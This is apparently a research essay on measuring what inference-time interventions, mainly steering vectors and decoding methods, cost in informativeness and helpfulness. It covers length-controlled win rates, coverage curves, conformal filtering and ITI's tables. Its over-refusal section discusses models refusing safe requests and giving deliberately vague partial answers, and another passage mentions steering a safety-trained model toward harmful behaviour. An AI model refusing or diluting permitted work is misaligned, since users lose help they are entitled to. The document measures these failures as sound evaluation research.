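AlpacaEval compares whole answers to 805 instructions of the kind people give chatbots. For each instruction, a language model judge chooses between an answer from the tested model and one from a comparison model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. To measure how much helpfulness an intervention removes, researchers can use the same model without the intervention as the comparison, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* does. A win rate below 50% then means that, on average, the judge prefers the answers produced without the intervention.

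Judges tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of GPT-4 with itself, changing only the instructions about length. The model won 64.3% of comparisons when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise while still giving all the necessary information. An intervention that pads a model's answers could therefore make the model seem more helpful. These figures come from a 2023 judge, and newer judges may have a different bias.

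Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a logistic regression. With a fixed comparison model, the log-odds that the judge prefers the tested model are

θ + φ tanh(ΔL/σ) + ψγ.

Here θ is the quality of the tested model, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients φ and ψ set how much length and difficulty matter. Tanh levels off, so an extra hundred words matter less when the gap is already large. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long.

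With this correction, GPT-4's win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

However, an intervention may shorten answers by removing useful content. Suppose it removes half the facts from many answers, and the judge's preference for the fuller versions lowers the log-odds of a win by 1.2. If everything else is equal, the raw win rate will be 23%. If the regression attributes the whole difference to length, the corrected win rate will be 50% and won't show the loss.

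Dubois and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The length correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large length effects in the regression, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared raw and length-controlled win rates with human judgements. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time. The raw win rate was 16.0%, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The length-controlled rate can still correlate better with Chatbot Arena, because that correlation concerns the ranking of many different models. When the same model answers at two lengths, more of the difference in length may reflect a difference in content.

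To solve this, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference of similar length. The judge then agreed closely with human raters, but the raters' preference for the concise answers rose to 29.6% because they were comparing those answers with other short ones. A matched reference helps to show whether an answer is good for its length, but it can't show whether the answer should have been longer.

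Reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and give each answer a single score, have a similar bias. Hu and colleagues tested ten of them, and every one gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. A drop in reward score can therefore reflect either lost content or harmless brevity, and padding may hide a loss of content.

Papers should report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length. If the raw rate falls well below 50% while the length-controlled rate stays close to it, the answers have probably become shorter, and someone needs to check what they left out.

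### Over-refusal tests and the answers between yes and no

Over-refusal tests use safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 of these. It also has 200 unsafe requests for contrast, which matter because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. OR-Bench also tests for over-refusal. On its hard subset, the four unsteered models in Goyal and Daumé's experiments complied with between 35% and 64% of requests.

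*XSTest* distinguishes full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes the two. It counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". This makes sense in a test of refusal, but it means that a vague or mistaken answer gets the same label as an excellent one.

Later papers often drop the middle category. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) counts only full refusals in its over-refusal rate. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the judge must answer either REFUSAL or COMPLY. The two-way judge in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts partial fulfilment as compliance, although the paper also has a five-level scale that separates partial from complete help.

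Suppose a model fully answers 90 of 100 safe requests and refuses ten. After an intervention, it fully answers 50, gives diluted answers to 45 and refuses five. The over-refusal rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, but 40 fewer requests get a full answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) puts such answers in a separate category, partial compliance, for replies that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague, ambiguous or incomplete.

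### Grading the helpfulness of safe answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale. It first labels each answer safe or unsafe, then grades the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. OpenAI developed this scale while training models to give what it calls safe completions, which are as helpful as its safety policy allows. This training changes the model's weights, so it isn't an inference-time intervention, but researchers could use the same grading for one.

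| Grade | Content of the safe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing of value, such as a flat refusal, or something irrelevant |
| 2 | No direct help with the task, but safety education or general guidance |
| 3 | Part of what the person asked for, or concrete alternatives that advance their goal |
| 4 | A full, clear and detailed response to the request |

In the example of the 100 safe requests, the average grade would fall from 3.70 to 3.40 if the diluted answers received a 3, even though the over-refusal rate improved.

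Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and reported results separately for benign requests, malicious requests and dual-use requests, whose purpose is unclear. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests, and more than a full grade more helpful on malicious ones. Adding safety advice to a flat refusal can raise its grade from 1 to 2, so the gain on malicious requests doesn't necessarily mean fuller answers. Human reviewers of 2,000 prompts found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%, and rated the two similarly for safety.

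Grading only the safe answers can make comparisons misleading, because an intervention changes which answers are safe. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 60 of 100 dual-use requests, with an average grade of 3.5, and unsafe answers to the rest. An intervention leaves the 60 safe answers unchanged and replaces the other 40 with flat refusals, which count as safe and are graded 1. The average grade of safe answers falls to 2.5, although no safe answer has become worse. Researchers can avoid this problem by also comparing grades on the requests that the model answered safely both with and without the intervention.

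Yuan and colleagues' grade 3 also groups partial answers with substitutes. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) separates them, using the categories none, alternative, partial and full. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scores responses to harmless requests on a five-point scale. A refusal gets a 1, an answer that is "partially helpful but incomplete, vague, or partly off-topic" gets a 3, and only a correct answer that is fully and directly helpful gets a 5.

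Whether missing content counts as a loss depends on the request. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) asks models to describe images that may contain dangerous instructions, and its ideal response describes only the safe parts. Object recall could penalise that response for its omissions. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) makes it easier to test whether an omission is a loss, using sets of three prompts with roughly the same task but benign, dual-use or malicious intent. A well-targeted intervention should remove detail from the response to the malicious prompt and leave the response to the benign one intact.

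### A minimum set of tests

No single score covers all these losses, but a fairly small set of tests would catch most of them:

1. Perplexity on neutral requests, MMLU and GSM8K are cheap ways to detect broken text, lost knowledge and damaged reasoning.
2. Tests of closely related behaviour, under both ordinary and harder conditions, reveal side effects that general exams miss.
3. Raw and length-controlled win rates against the same model without the intervention show whether a judge still prefers its ordinary answers. Reporting the average lengths helps readers interpret any difference between the two rates.
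4. An over-refusal set with both safe and unsafe requests shows whether the model is refusing the right ones. Partial answers need their own label.
5. Helpfulness grades on safe requests show whether the answers have become vague or incomplete, with a separate safety score for requests that could be dangerous.
6. Recall of reference facts, on at least a sample of open questions, shows which correct content has gone, including omissions that a judge without such a list might overlook.

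## How can two methods be compared at equal informativeness?

Because a model can lower its error rate just by saying less, a fair comparison requires settings at which both methods convey the same amount of correct content. The default settings will rarely meet this condition, so researchers need to run each method at several strengths and compare the resulting curves of error rate against correct content.

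### Error and coverage curves

The comparison needs one measure of error and one of coverage. For written answers, these might be the share of claims that are false and the recall of reference facts. For captions, they might be CHAIR and object recall. For refusal nudges, researchers can hold the rate of false refusals equal instead. The prompts and scoring rules must be the same for both methods. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's GSM8K score from 23% to 57% just by changing the rule that extracts the final answer from its text.

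Researchers then run each method at several strengths, including zero, and plot coverage on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical one. The untouched model gives only one point, so it has to be made to say less in some simple way, such as cutting off the ends of its answers, to produce a baseline curve. This curve shows how far errors fall when the model merely says less. An intervention is useful to the extent that its curve lies below the baseline.

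If no setting gives exactly the coverage c at which the methods are to be compared, researchers can interpolate between the two nearest settings. If these have coverage c₁ and c₂ and error rates e₁ and e₂, the estimated error rate is

e₁ + (c − c₁)(e₂ − e₁)/(c₂ − c₁).

A developer could achieve this rate, on average, by using one setting on a random share of the prompts and the other setting on the rest. This mix matches the rate exactly if both measures are averages over prompts, as CHAIRs is, but only approximately for CHAIRi, which pools the object mentions from all captions.

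Two settings per method are too few for a comparison. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, warns that some methods respond erratically as the strength changes, with isolated peaks that are not reliable settings. Extrapolating beyond the strongest setting tested is even riskier.

A developer who can tolerate only a small loss may prefer to set a limit on the loss and then look for the strongest effect within it. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) did this for steering vectors on four small open models and seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, Raj picked the steering strength that changed it most without lowering scores on three multiple-choice tests by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Multiple-choice tests can fail to detect that a model's answers have become shorter, but the same procedure would work with a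 limit on lost coverage.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Method and setting | Coverage | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, full answers | 60% | 20% |
| Untouched model, last quarter cut | 52% | 16% |
| Untouched model, last half cut | 40% | 11% |
| Steering vector, α = 1 | 54% | 15% |
| Steering vector, α = 2 | 44% | 10% |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 58% | 17% |
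| Contrastive decoding, α = 2 | 52% | 13% |

A paper that compared only the strongest settings would report that steering lowered the error rate from 20% to 10% and that contrastive decoding lowered it only to 13%.

At a coverage of 52%, the untouched model has an error rate of 16% and contrastive decoding has 13%. Interpolating between the two steering settings gives steering an error rate of 10 + (52 − 44)(15 − 10)/(54 − 44) = 14%. Steering's gain has shrunk from ten points to two and contrastive decoding's from seven to three, so contrastive decoding is now the better method.

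The choice of coverage also matters. At 44% coverage, the untouched model's interpolated error rate is 12.7%, so steering's gain is 2.7 points. The table has no result for contrastive decoding at that coverage, because even the method's strongest setting covers 52% of the facts. Two methods' curves can also cross, so papers should compare methods at more than one level of coverage.

### Cheaper ways to control for length

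Few papers plot such curves. Most that worry about short answers control for length instead, because counting words is easier than counting facts.

The simplest control is to give both methods the same token limit. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), for example, reports CHAIR with captions limited to 64, 128 or 256 new tokens. But a limit affects only captions that would have exceeded it. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, the intervention's captions were still shorter than the ordinary ones at each limit.

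Researchers can also cut all captions to the same length after the model writes them. This removes more of the difference, although captions that ended early stay short. It also discards the later text, where *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* found invented objects are most common, so the comparison can't show whether a method helps there.

Another option is to divide errors by length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts invented objects per 100 tokens. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 model produced about 1.1, and the paper's method produced fewer. The paper concludes that the improvement is not simply due to shorter captions. That doesn't follow, because cutting off the least reliable part of a caption also lowers errors per token, as does padding the caption.

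A length penalty raises the end token's score during generation, so the model tends to stop sooner. The text usually ends more naturally than truncated text, and varying the penalty gives a curve of results at different lengths. However, the penalty doesn't control which facts the model keeps.

Later claims tend to be less reliable, so truncation and length penalties are still worthwhile baselines. There is little reason to use an intervention that doesn't outperform truncation at equal coverage.

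Comparing whole curves gives stronger evidence, even if length is on the horizontal axis. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), which trains the model instead of intervening at inference, a trained version of LLaVA-NeXT had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%, so brevity can't explain the improvement. Longer text could still contain fewer facts, so the comparison also relies on the paper's separate finding that coverage was comparable.

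### Deleting the least certain claims

The hardest baseline to beat takes the unmodified model's answer and removes the claims most likely to be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, built a version with GPT-4. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims. A scoring method rates how certain each claim is, the software deletes every claim below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new answer.

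Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the threshold. For each of n answers that people have already checked, it finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1)p, rounded up, where p is the target probability. After filtering at that threshold, a new answer to a similar question has a probability of at least p of containing no false claims. With 30 checked answers and a target of 95%, the position is 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, so the method uses the highest of the 30 thresholds.

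Mohri and Hashimoto compared several ways of scoring claims. One scored them at random, and another deleted the last claims first, which amounts to truncation. A third used GPT-4's stated confidence, and a fourth generated five more answers and counted how many supported each claim. The fourth method raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from about 25% to 80%, while keeping about half of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto checked only 50 biographies, but they labelled every claim themselves.

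In one of their examples, the filter removed the date of birth and a claim about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept the mention of his work at *The Globe and Mail*. In another, it removed everything about the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, so the output only recommended a search engine.

This baseline is hard to beat because it chooses what to omit by how doubtful it is, while truncation chooses by position. A truthfulness intervention is supposed to use the same information, namely the model's own signs of which claims are shaky. If a steered model makes as many errors as the filtered one at equal coverage, steering has achieved no more than leaving out doubtful claims would. To do better, an intervention has to detect errors more accurately than the scoring method does, or replace false claims with true ones. Filtering can't do the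 latter, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*

This baseline also takes much more compute than steering, because it generates five extra answers and checks every claim against them, while steering only adds a vector. A steering method that comes close to the baseline may therefore still be worth using, so researchers should report compute next to the error rate. They don't need the statistical guarantee for this comparison and can vary the threshold to draw a curve.

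Empty answers can distort that curve because, by convention, they count as fully supported. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, which had searched for documents before answering. With a 95% target, only 11% to 43% of the claims remained, depending on the model and question set, and 17% to 60% of the answers had any content left. On one set of questions, 17% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers had content, and 89% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers raises that rate to about 98%.

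Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of non-empty answers and their accuracy. They also check whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question, which is especially useful for detecting the loss of a key fact.

A small increase in the reliability target can sharply reduce the share of claims that remain. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 20% to 60% of claims remained at a 90% target, but only 4% to 31% at a 95% target. Comparing methods at a single target would reveal little about how many claims they keep at other targets.

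### Two captioning studies

Both of these studies used small open models to describe photographs, so their figures may not carry over to written answers or larger models.

*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) contains an early comparison of a method with plain shortening. The method fine-tunes models to stop sooner, so it isn't an inference-time intervention. Ordinary training penalises a model for favouring the end token wherever the training caption continues, even if the model has already described everything it can make out. Yue and colleagues removed that penalty, then compared the result with truncation and a length penalty at several settings, plotting hallucination against object recall.

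On LLaVA-1.5 7B, their method shortened captions from 100.6 words to 79.7. CHAIRs fell from 50.0% to 40.2%, while recall fell only from 77.1% to 75.7%. Truncation and the length penalty either removed fewer errors or lost more recall. Their method removed 244 invented objects and 93 real ones, so 72% of the removed objects were invented. Removing objects at random would have made that share about 27%, the proportion of invented objects in the original captions.

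Results on the other models show why a curve is necessary. On MiniGPT-v2, CHAIRs fell from 38.0% to 27.0% and recall rose slightly, so the method was better even without matching. On the original LLaVA, CHAIRs fell from 35.4% to 27.0%, but recall also fell from 64.8% to 57.1% and CHAIRi barely changed. Truncation might have done as well on LLaVA, but Yue and colleagues plotted the baselines only for LLaVA-1.5. Each result comes from a single run on 500 images, with no confidence intervals.

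In *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) tested a true inference-time intervention. They added two steering vectors. The first controls whether the model relies on the picture over its general knowledge, and the second controls whether it relies on the picture over accompanying text. They found the first using pictures that defy common sense, such as a blue banana. They chose the direction and strength for each model on separate images, then measured CHAIR on full captions and on the first 64 tokens. The table shows each figure without and with steering. The last column gives the share of relevant objects mentioned in full captions on AMBER, another captioning benchmark.

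| Model | CHAIRs, full captions | CHAIRs, first 64 tokens | CHAIRi, first 64 tokens | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% → 35.8% | 43.4% → 30.8% | 13.51% → 10.72% | 49.4% → 46.7% |
| Shikra | 61.0% → 44.0% | 41.8% → 32.0% | 14.17% → 10.43% | 51.4% → 50.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% → 38.0% | 30.4% → 28.4% | 9.80% → 9.95% | 53.3% → 50.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6% → 36.0% | 38.6% → 28.2% | 12.76% → 9.97% | 53.8% → 51.9% |

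On Qwen-VL, the improvement in CHAIRs shrank from 12.8 points to 2.0, and CHAIRi rose slightly. Most of the apparent gain on that model therefore came from the later part of the captions, where steering may have removed errors or just removed text. On the other three models, about 60% of the improvement remained.

Cutting captions short reduced hallucination more than steering did. Unsteered Qwen-VL captions cut to 64 tokens had a CHAIRs of 30.4%, compared with 38.0% for full-length steered captions. But cutting also lowered F1 from 75.4% to 73.8%, while steering raised it to 76.1%, which suggests that cutting was less selective.

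The 64-token test still doesn't equalize coverage between methods. Wu and colleagues report F1 with it instead of recall, which could hide a loss of real objects. Coverage on AMBER fell on all four models, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. The paper also varies the steering strength, and in one sweep CHAIRs on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 57.6% to 36.6% and then 18.8%. But the sweeps list only error and repetition rates, so readers can't tell how many real objects were also lost.

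### Pitfalls

Two captions of the same length can contain different amounts of information. One method that Wu and colleagues tested, PAI, increases the model's attention to the image. Given a photograph of red scissors, the model with PAI repeatedly wrote that the scissors were on a table. CHAIRi counts every mention of an object, so repeating a real object lowers the score without removing any invented ones. On LLaVA-1.5, PAI had the lowest CHAIRi of all the methods, but its repetition rate was 16 times that of the unmodified model. Counting each object once per caption avoids this problem.

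Equal averages can also hide large losses on particular prompts. An intervention might raise coverage from 50% to 60% on easy questions and lower it from 50% to 40% on medical ones, leaving the average unchanged if there are equal numbers of each. Singh measured how often gains and losses cancel out in this way among compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. Across 1,707 comparisons with the original models, the share of test items whose result changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models got different items right.

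Steering has a similar problem, because a vector that works on average can still push the model the wrong way on some samples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports the share of those samples as well as the average effect. Researchers could do the same for informativeness by reporting the share of prompts on which coverage fell by, say, more than a fifth.

To compare two methods at equal informativeness, researchers should find a setting at which their average coverage matches, and keep every prompt. Keeping only the pairs of answers that have similar lengths with and without the intervention biases the sample, because the intervention affects which pairs qualify. If it leaves 60 of 100 answers unchanged and halves the other 40, this filter keeps the 60 and discards every answer that lost content, so the intervention will look harmless.

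Choosing the strength on the test data also makes a method look better than it is. Suppose ten settings have the same true error rate, and each measured rate has a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring setting will look about three points better than it is. Settings tested on the same prompts have partly correlated errors, so the real bias is usually smaller. Choosing the strength on separate data and then keeping it fixed, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* requires, avoids this bias.

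Raj also froze each setting before the final tests. The effects on behaviour in the selection data correlated strongly with those in the new data (0.945). But only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point budget passed both the behaviour and capability tests on new data, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point budget.

Some of those failures may be due more to small samples than to damage. An intervention passed only if the lower confidence limit on its change in score stayed within the budget for each exam. If an intervention changes the result on 5% of 1,500 questions, that limit is about one point below the measured change. An intervention that did no harm on average could therefore easily fail under the 1-point budget.

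### Null controls

A method can beat truncation for a reason other than the one its developers give. For example, any disturbance to a model's activations may make it more hesitant. A null control tests for this possibility by replacing the component that supposedly produces the effect with one that should have no effect, while keeping the intervention's size or side effects the same.

Raj compared steering vectors with three null controls: a random direction of the same length, a direction derived from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and a direction that changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors changed the target behaviours much more than any of these controls, so general disturbance of the model can't explain most of the effect.

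How much a control can show depends on which features of the steering vector it preserves. *SteerCheck* (2026) notes that an ordinary random direction matches the steering vector only in scale. Most such directions have little to do with the patterns the model normally uses, so they are fairly easy to beat. A stricter control picks a random direction from among the eight main patterns of variation in the activations. The paper's strictest control keeps the original pairs of examples but randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as positive. The resulting vector can still partly resemble the real one, in which case the control may retain some of the real effect.

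Researchers would do best to compare methods at the same loss of content. They could increase the strength of a random direction until it removes as many correct facts as the "truthful" direction does, then compare the error rates. If the rates are equal, the "truthful" direction has no special connection with truth. Other interventions can be tested on the same principle. For contrastive decoding, researchers can replace the corrupted run's scores with random noise. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* compares its rule for when to intervene with a simpler rule that intervenes equally often.

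### Testing for a difference, and for no loss

Both methods should answer the same prompts so that researchers can compare them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are much harder than others, and a paired comparison removes that variation. For the compressed models, Singh estimates that pairing cuts the required number of test items to about a quarter.

Comparing curves takes a little more care because the point where coverage matches is itself an estimate. A paired bootstrap can account for this uncertainty. Researchers randomly resample the prompts, allowing repeats, keep each method's answers to them, redraw both curves, and record the difference in error at the chosen coverage. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences gives a confidence interval. Researchers should resample whole prompts, since claims within one answer aren't independent.

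A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. In *BTS* (2026), a study of contrastive decoding, comparing the picture with a noisy copy changed CHAIRi by between −1.5 and +2.3 percentage points. That range includes zero, but also an increase that many developers would care about. Removing the picture from the comparison run made captions 16% shorter and raised CHAIRi by 0.3 to 4.7 points, which is good evidence of harm.

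Anyone who claims that an intervention loses no information should first state the smallest loss that would matter, called the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before running the experiment and basing it on a practical need. A non-inferiority test then supports the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the change in coverage excludes losses as large as the margin or larger. An equivalence test also rules out gains larger than the margin, which matters if the claim is that two methods are interchangeable.

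The required number of prompts depends on how much the effect varies between them. If s is the standard deviation of the change in coverage per prompt and m is the margin, a non-inferiority test needs about

6.2 (s/m)²

prompts. This gives an 80% chance of success when the true average loss is zero, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a method whose loss equals the margin. If s is 20 percentage points, a margin of two points takes about 620 prompts, and a margin of one point takes about 2,500. Captioning studies often use 500 images, which would be too few for either.

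Singh uses the same multiplier for equivalence tests, but it gives them only a 60% chance of success because the result has to pass the test at both limits. An 80% chance requires a multiplier of about 8.6.

Developers rarely do any of this when they claim that a change to a model is harmless. Singh audited 16 published claims that compressed models were equivalent to the originals and found none with a margin set in advance.

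## What do steering vectors cost?

Few steering papers plot error against coverage, but many, including the 2023 paper that introduced ITI, report enough numbers for readers to work out part of the loss in informativeness and helpfulness.

### Building and adding a steering vector

Developers usually build a steering vector v from average activations h at one layer, recorded on texts that show the target behaviour and on texts that don't, such as true and false answers to the same questions:

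v = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it).

While the model answers, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at each token:

h′ = h + αv.

Activations usually have thousands of numbers. If they had only two, averages of (2, 5) and (1, 7) would give v = (2, 5) − (1, 7) = (1, −2), and α = 2 would change an activation of (3, 4) to (3, 4) + 2(1, −2) = (5, 0). A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

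Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as their topics, but keeps every consistent difference between them, including ones the developer didn't intend. If the true answers also tend to be shorter or more cautious than the false ones, the vector will point partly towards shorter or more cautious text.

The right strength is hard to predict. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small open models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question, and collected 1.4 million answers. A language model judged whether each answer showed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently, but not how much information it contained. As the steering strength α increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Average success rates were only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method,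 partly because the averages include strengths that were much too weak or too strong. The useful range varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts, so a fixed α will push some answers too far.

### ITI and the informativeness its tables imply

Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier, using the activations of the small open model LLaMA-7B, could tell true answers from false ones far more reliably than the model answered questions. They reasoned that shifting the activations in the "true" direction might bring the answers closer to what the model already represented.

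*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI) paired the *TruthfulQA* questions with their true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 examples. For each attention head, a linear classifier, called a probe, was trained on four-fifths of the examples and tested on the rest. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, but many did no better than chance. ITI intervenes only on the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, θ is the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. ITI adds ασθ to the head's output at every new token, where α is the number of standard deviations to shift.

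Li and colleagues tried many values of K and α. The combined score for truth and informativeness followed an inverted U, and they chose K = 48 heads and α = 15. Raising α increased both truthfulness and the number of "I have no comment" answers. The training examples may partly explain this, because "I have no comment" is the correct reference answer to some *TruthfulQA* questions. A vector built from such answers could point partly towards abstaining in general.

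The paper's tables list the share of true answers and a combined score, which Li and colleagues define as the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative answers. The tables omit the share of informative answers, but dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives it. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, and few-shot prompting puts example questions and answers in the prompt.

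| Model and method | True | True×Info | Implied share informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 97% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1% | 36.1% | 77% |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 89% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | 96% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 99% |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% | 98% |
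| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 93% |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% | 84% |

The loss of informativeness varied widely between models. Alpaca's truthfulness doubled with almost no loss, while Vicuna's share of uninformative answers rose from about 7% to 16%.

Abstention can't account for all of Vicuna's gain, though. The shares of true answers and informative answers limit how many could be both. At most 60% of Vicuna's informative answers were true without ITI. At least 86% were true with it, even if every uninformative answer counted as true. The same calculation for LLaMA-7B gives at most 33% without ITI and at least 43% with it. ITI therefore made the informative answers more accurate, at least as scored by the fine-tuned GPT-3 models used to judge them.

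Few-shot prompting made LLaMA-7B about as truthful as ITI did (49.5% against 49.1%) and left every answer informative. Adding ITI to few-shot prompting raised truthfulness by four points but lowered informativeness by about the same amount, so the share of answers both true and informative rose by between 0.1 and 4 points. For this model, steering offered little to a developer who could fit some examples in the prompt.

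Choosing by truth score alone can also lead to the wrong version of a method. Li and colleagues compared selecting whole heads with a "point-wise" version, which selects individual numbers from the outputs of all the heads.

| Selection | True | True×Info | Implied share informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | 55.3% | 39.2% | 71% |
| Whole heads | 45.1% | 42.3% | 94% |

Point-wise selection scores ten points higher than whole-head selection on truth but three points lower on the combined score. The ranking on the combined score is uncertain, because the share of answers that are both true and informative could be from 26% to 55% for point-wise selection and from 39% to 45% for whole heads. Perplexity on ordinary web text does count against point-wise selection, which raised it from about 9 to 55, while whole-head selection raised it only to 11.

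Li and colleagues also tested random directions at the same strength as ITI. These barely changed the truth score (32.3%, against 31.6% with no intervention), which shows that the direction matters. But they also barely changed the model's predictions on web text, much less than the truthful directions did. The test therefore doesn't rule out that steering in some other direction would have made the model abstain just as often if it had disrupted those predictions as much.

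Evidence from outside *TruthfulQA* is more limited. With the same vectors and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. In all three tests the model chose between prepared answers, so the tests did not measure how much it would have written.

### Why a small push might be cheap

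Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a theory of how fast the benefits and costs of steering grow. They measure alignment as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is the size of the added vector and B₀ is the score without steering, then

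B(r) ≥ tanh(ar + artanh B₀),

where a depends on the model and the vector. In other words, steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2ar). The curve is S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle, so alignment rises roughly linearly with r until most answers are aligned.

They measure helpfulness as P, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If P₀ is that probability without steering, then

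P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)c(1 + k²r²/2)).

Here k measures how strongly steering disturbs the answer. The constant c lies between 0 and 1, and the bound is exact at r = 0 only when c is 1. For small r, the bound falls with the square of r.

The two rates differ because steering consistently raises the logits of aligned answers relative to misaligned ones, but on an unrelated question it should raise the logits of wrong answers about as often as it lowers them. Even weak steering therefore affects alignment, while small shifts on the unrelated question largely cancel out, leaving only a loss that grows with their square.

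Suppose a model starts with 25% aligned answers and 80% correct ones. This example uses a = 0.5 and k = 0.5, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments. It also sets c to 1 and treats both bounds as exact.

| Vector size r | Aligned answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 48% | 78% |
| 2 | 71% | 73% |
| 4 | 95% | 57% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 31% |

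The first step adds about 23 points of alignment and lowers accuracy by two points, while the last adds five points of alignment and lowers accuracy by 26. A developer who accepted this model would steer moderately, stopping well short of complete alignment.

Experiments on Llama 2 13B produced curves of roughly these shapes. A vector of size 2.5 was enough to change the alignment score from negative to positive, or from positive to negative when Wolf and colleagues steered a safety-trained version towards harmful behaviour. In both cases, the loss on three MMLU subjects was fairly small. Performance on coding problems also peaked when the vector's size was near zero and fell as the vector grew in either direction.

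The proofs rest on three assumptions: the change in the model's final activations is proportional to r, it separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, and its effect on the most likely answers to unrelated questions is random. Wolf and colleagues checked all three on Llama 2 13B and found them approximately true for small vectors, but the change is no longer proportional to r for large ones.

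The third assumption is the most doubtful for informativeness, because a truthfulness vector is related to factual questions. If it consistently raises the score of the end token, or of phrases such as "it depends", the shifts all go the same way and don't cancel out. The loss would then grow linearly from the start and be noticeable even with weak steering. The theory also defines helpfulness as getting the answer right, so it doesn't penalize a correct answer that leaves out half of what the person needed.

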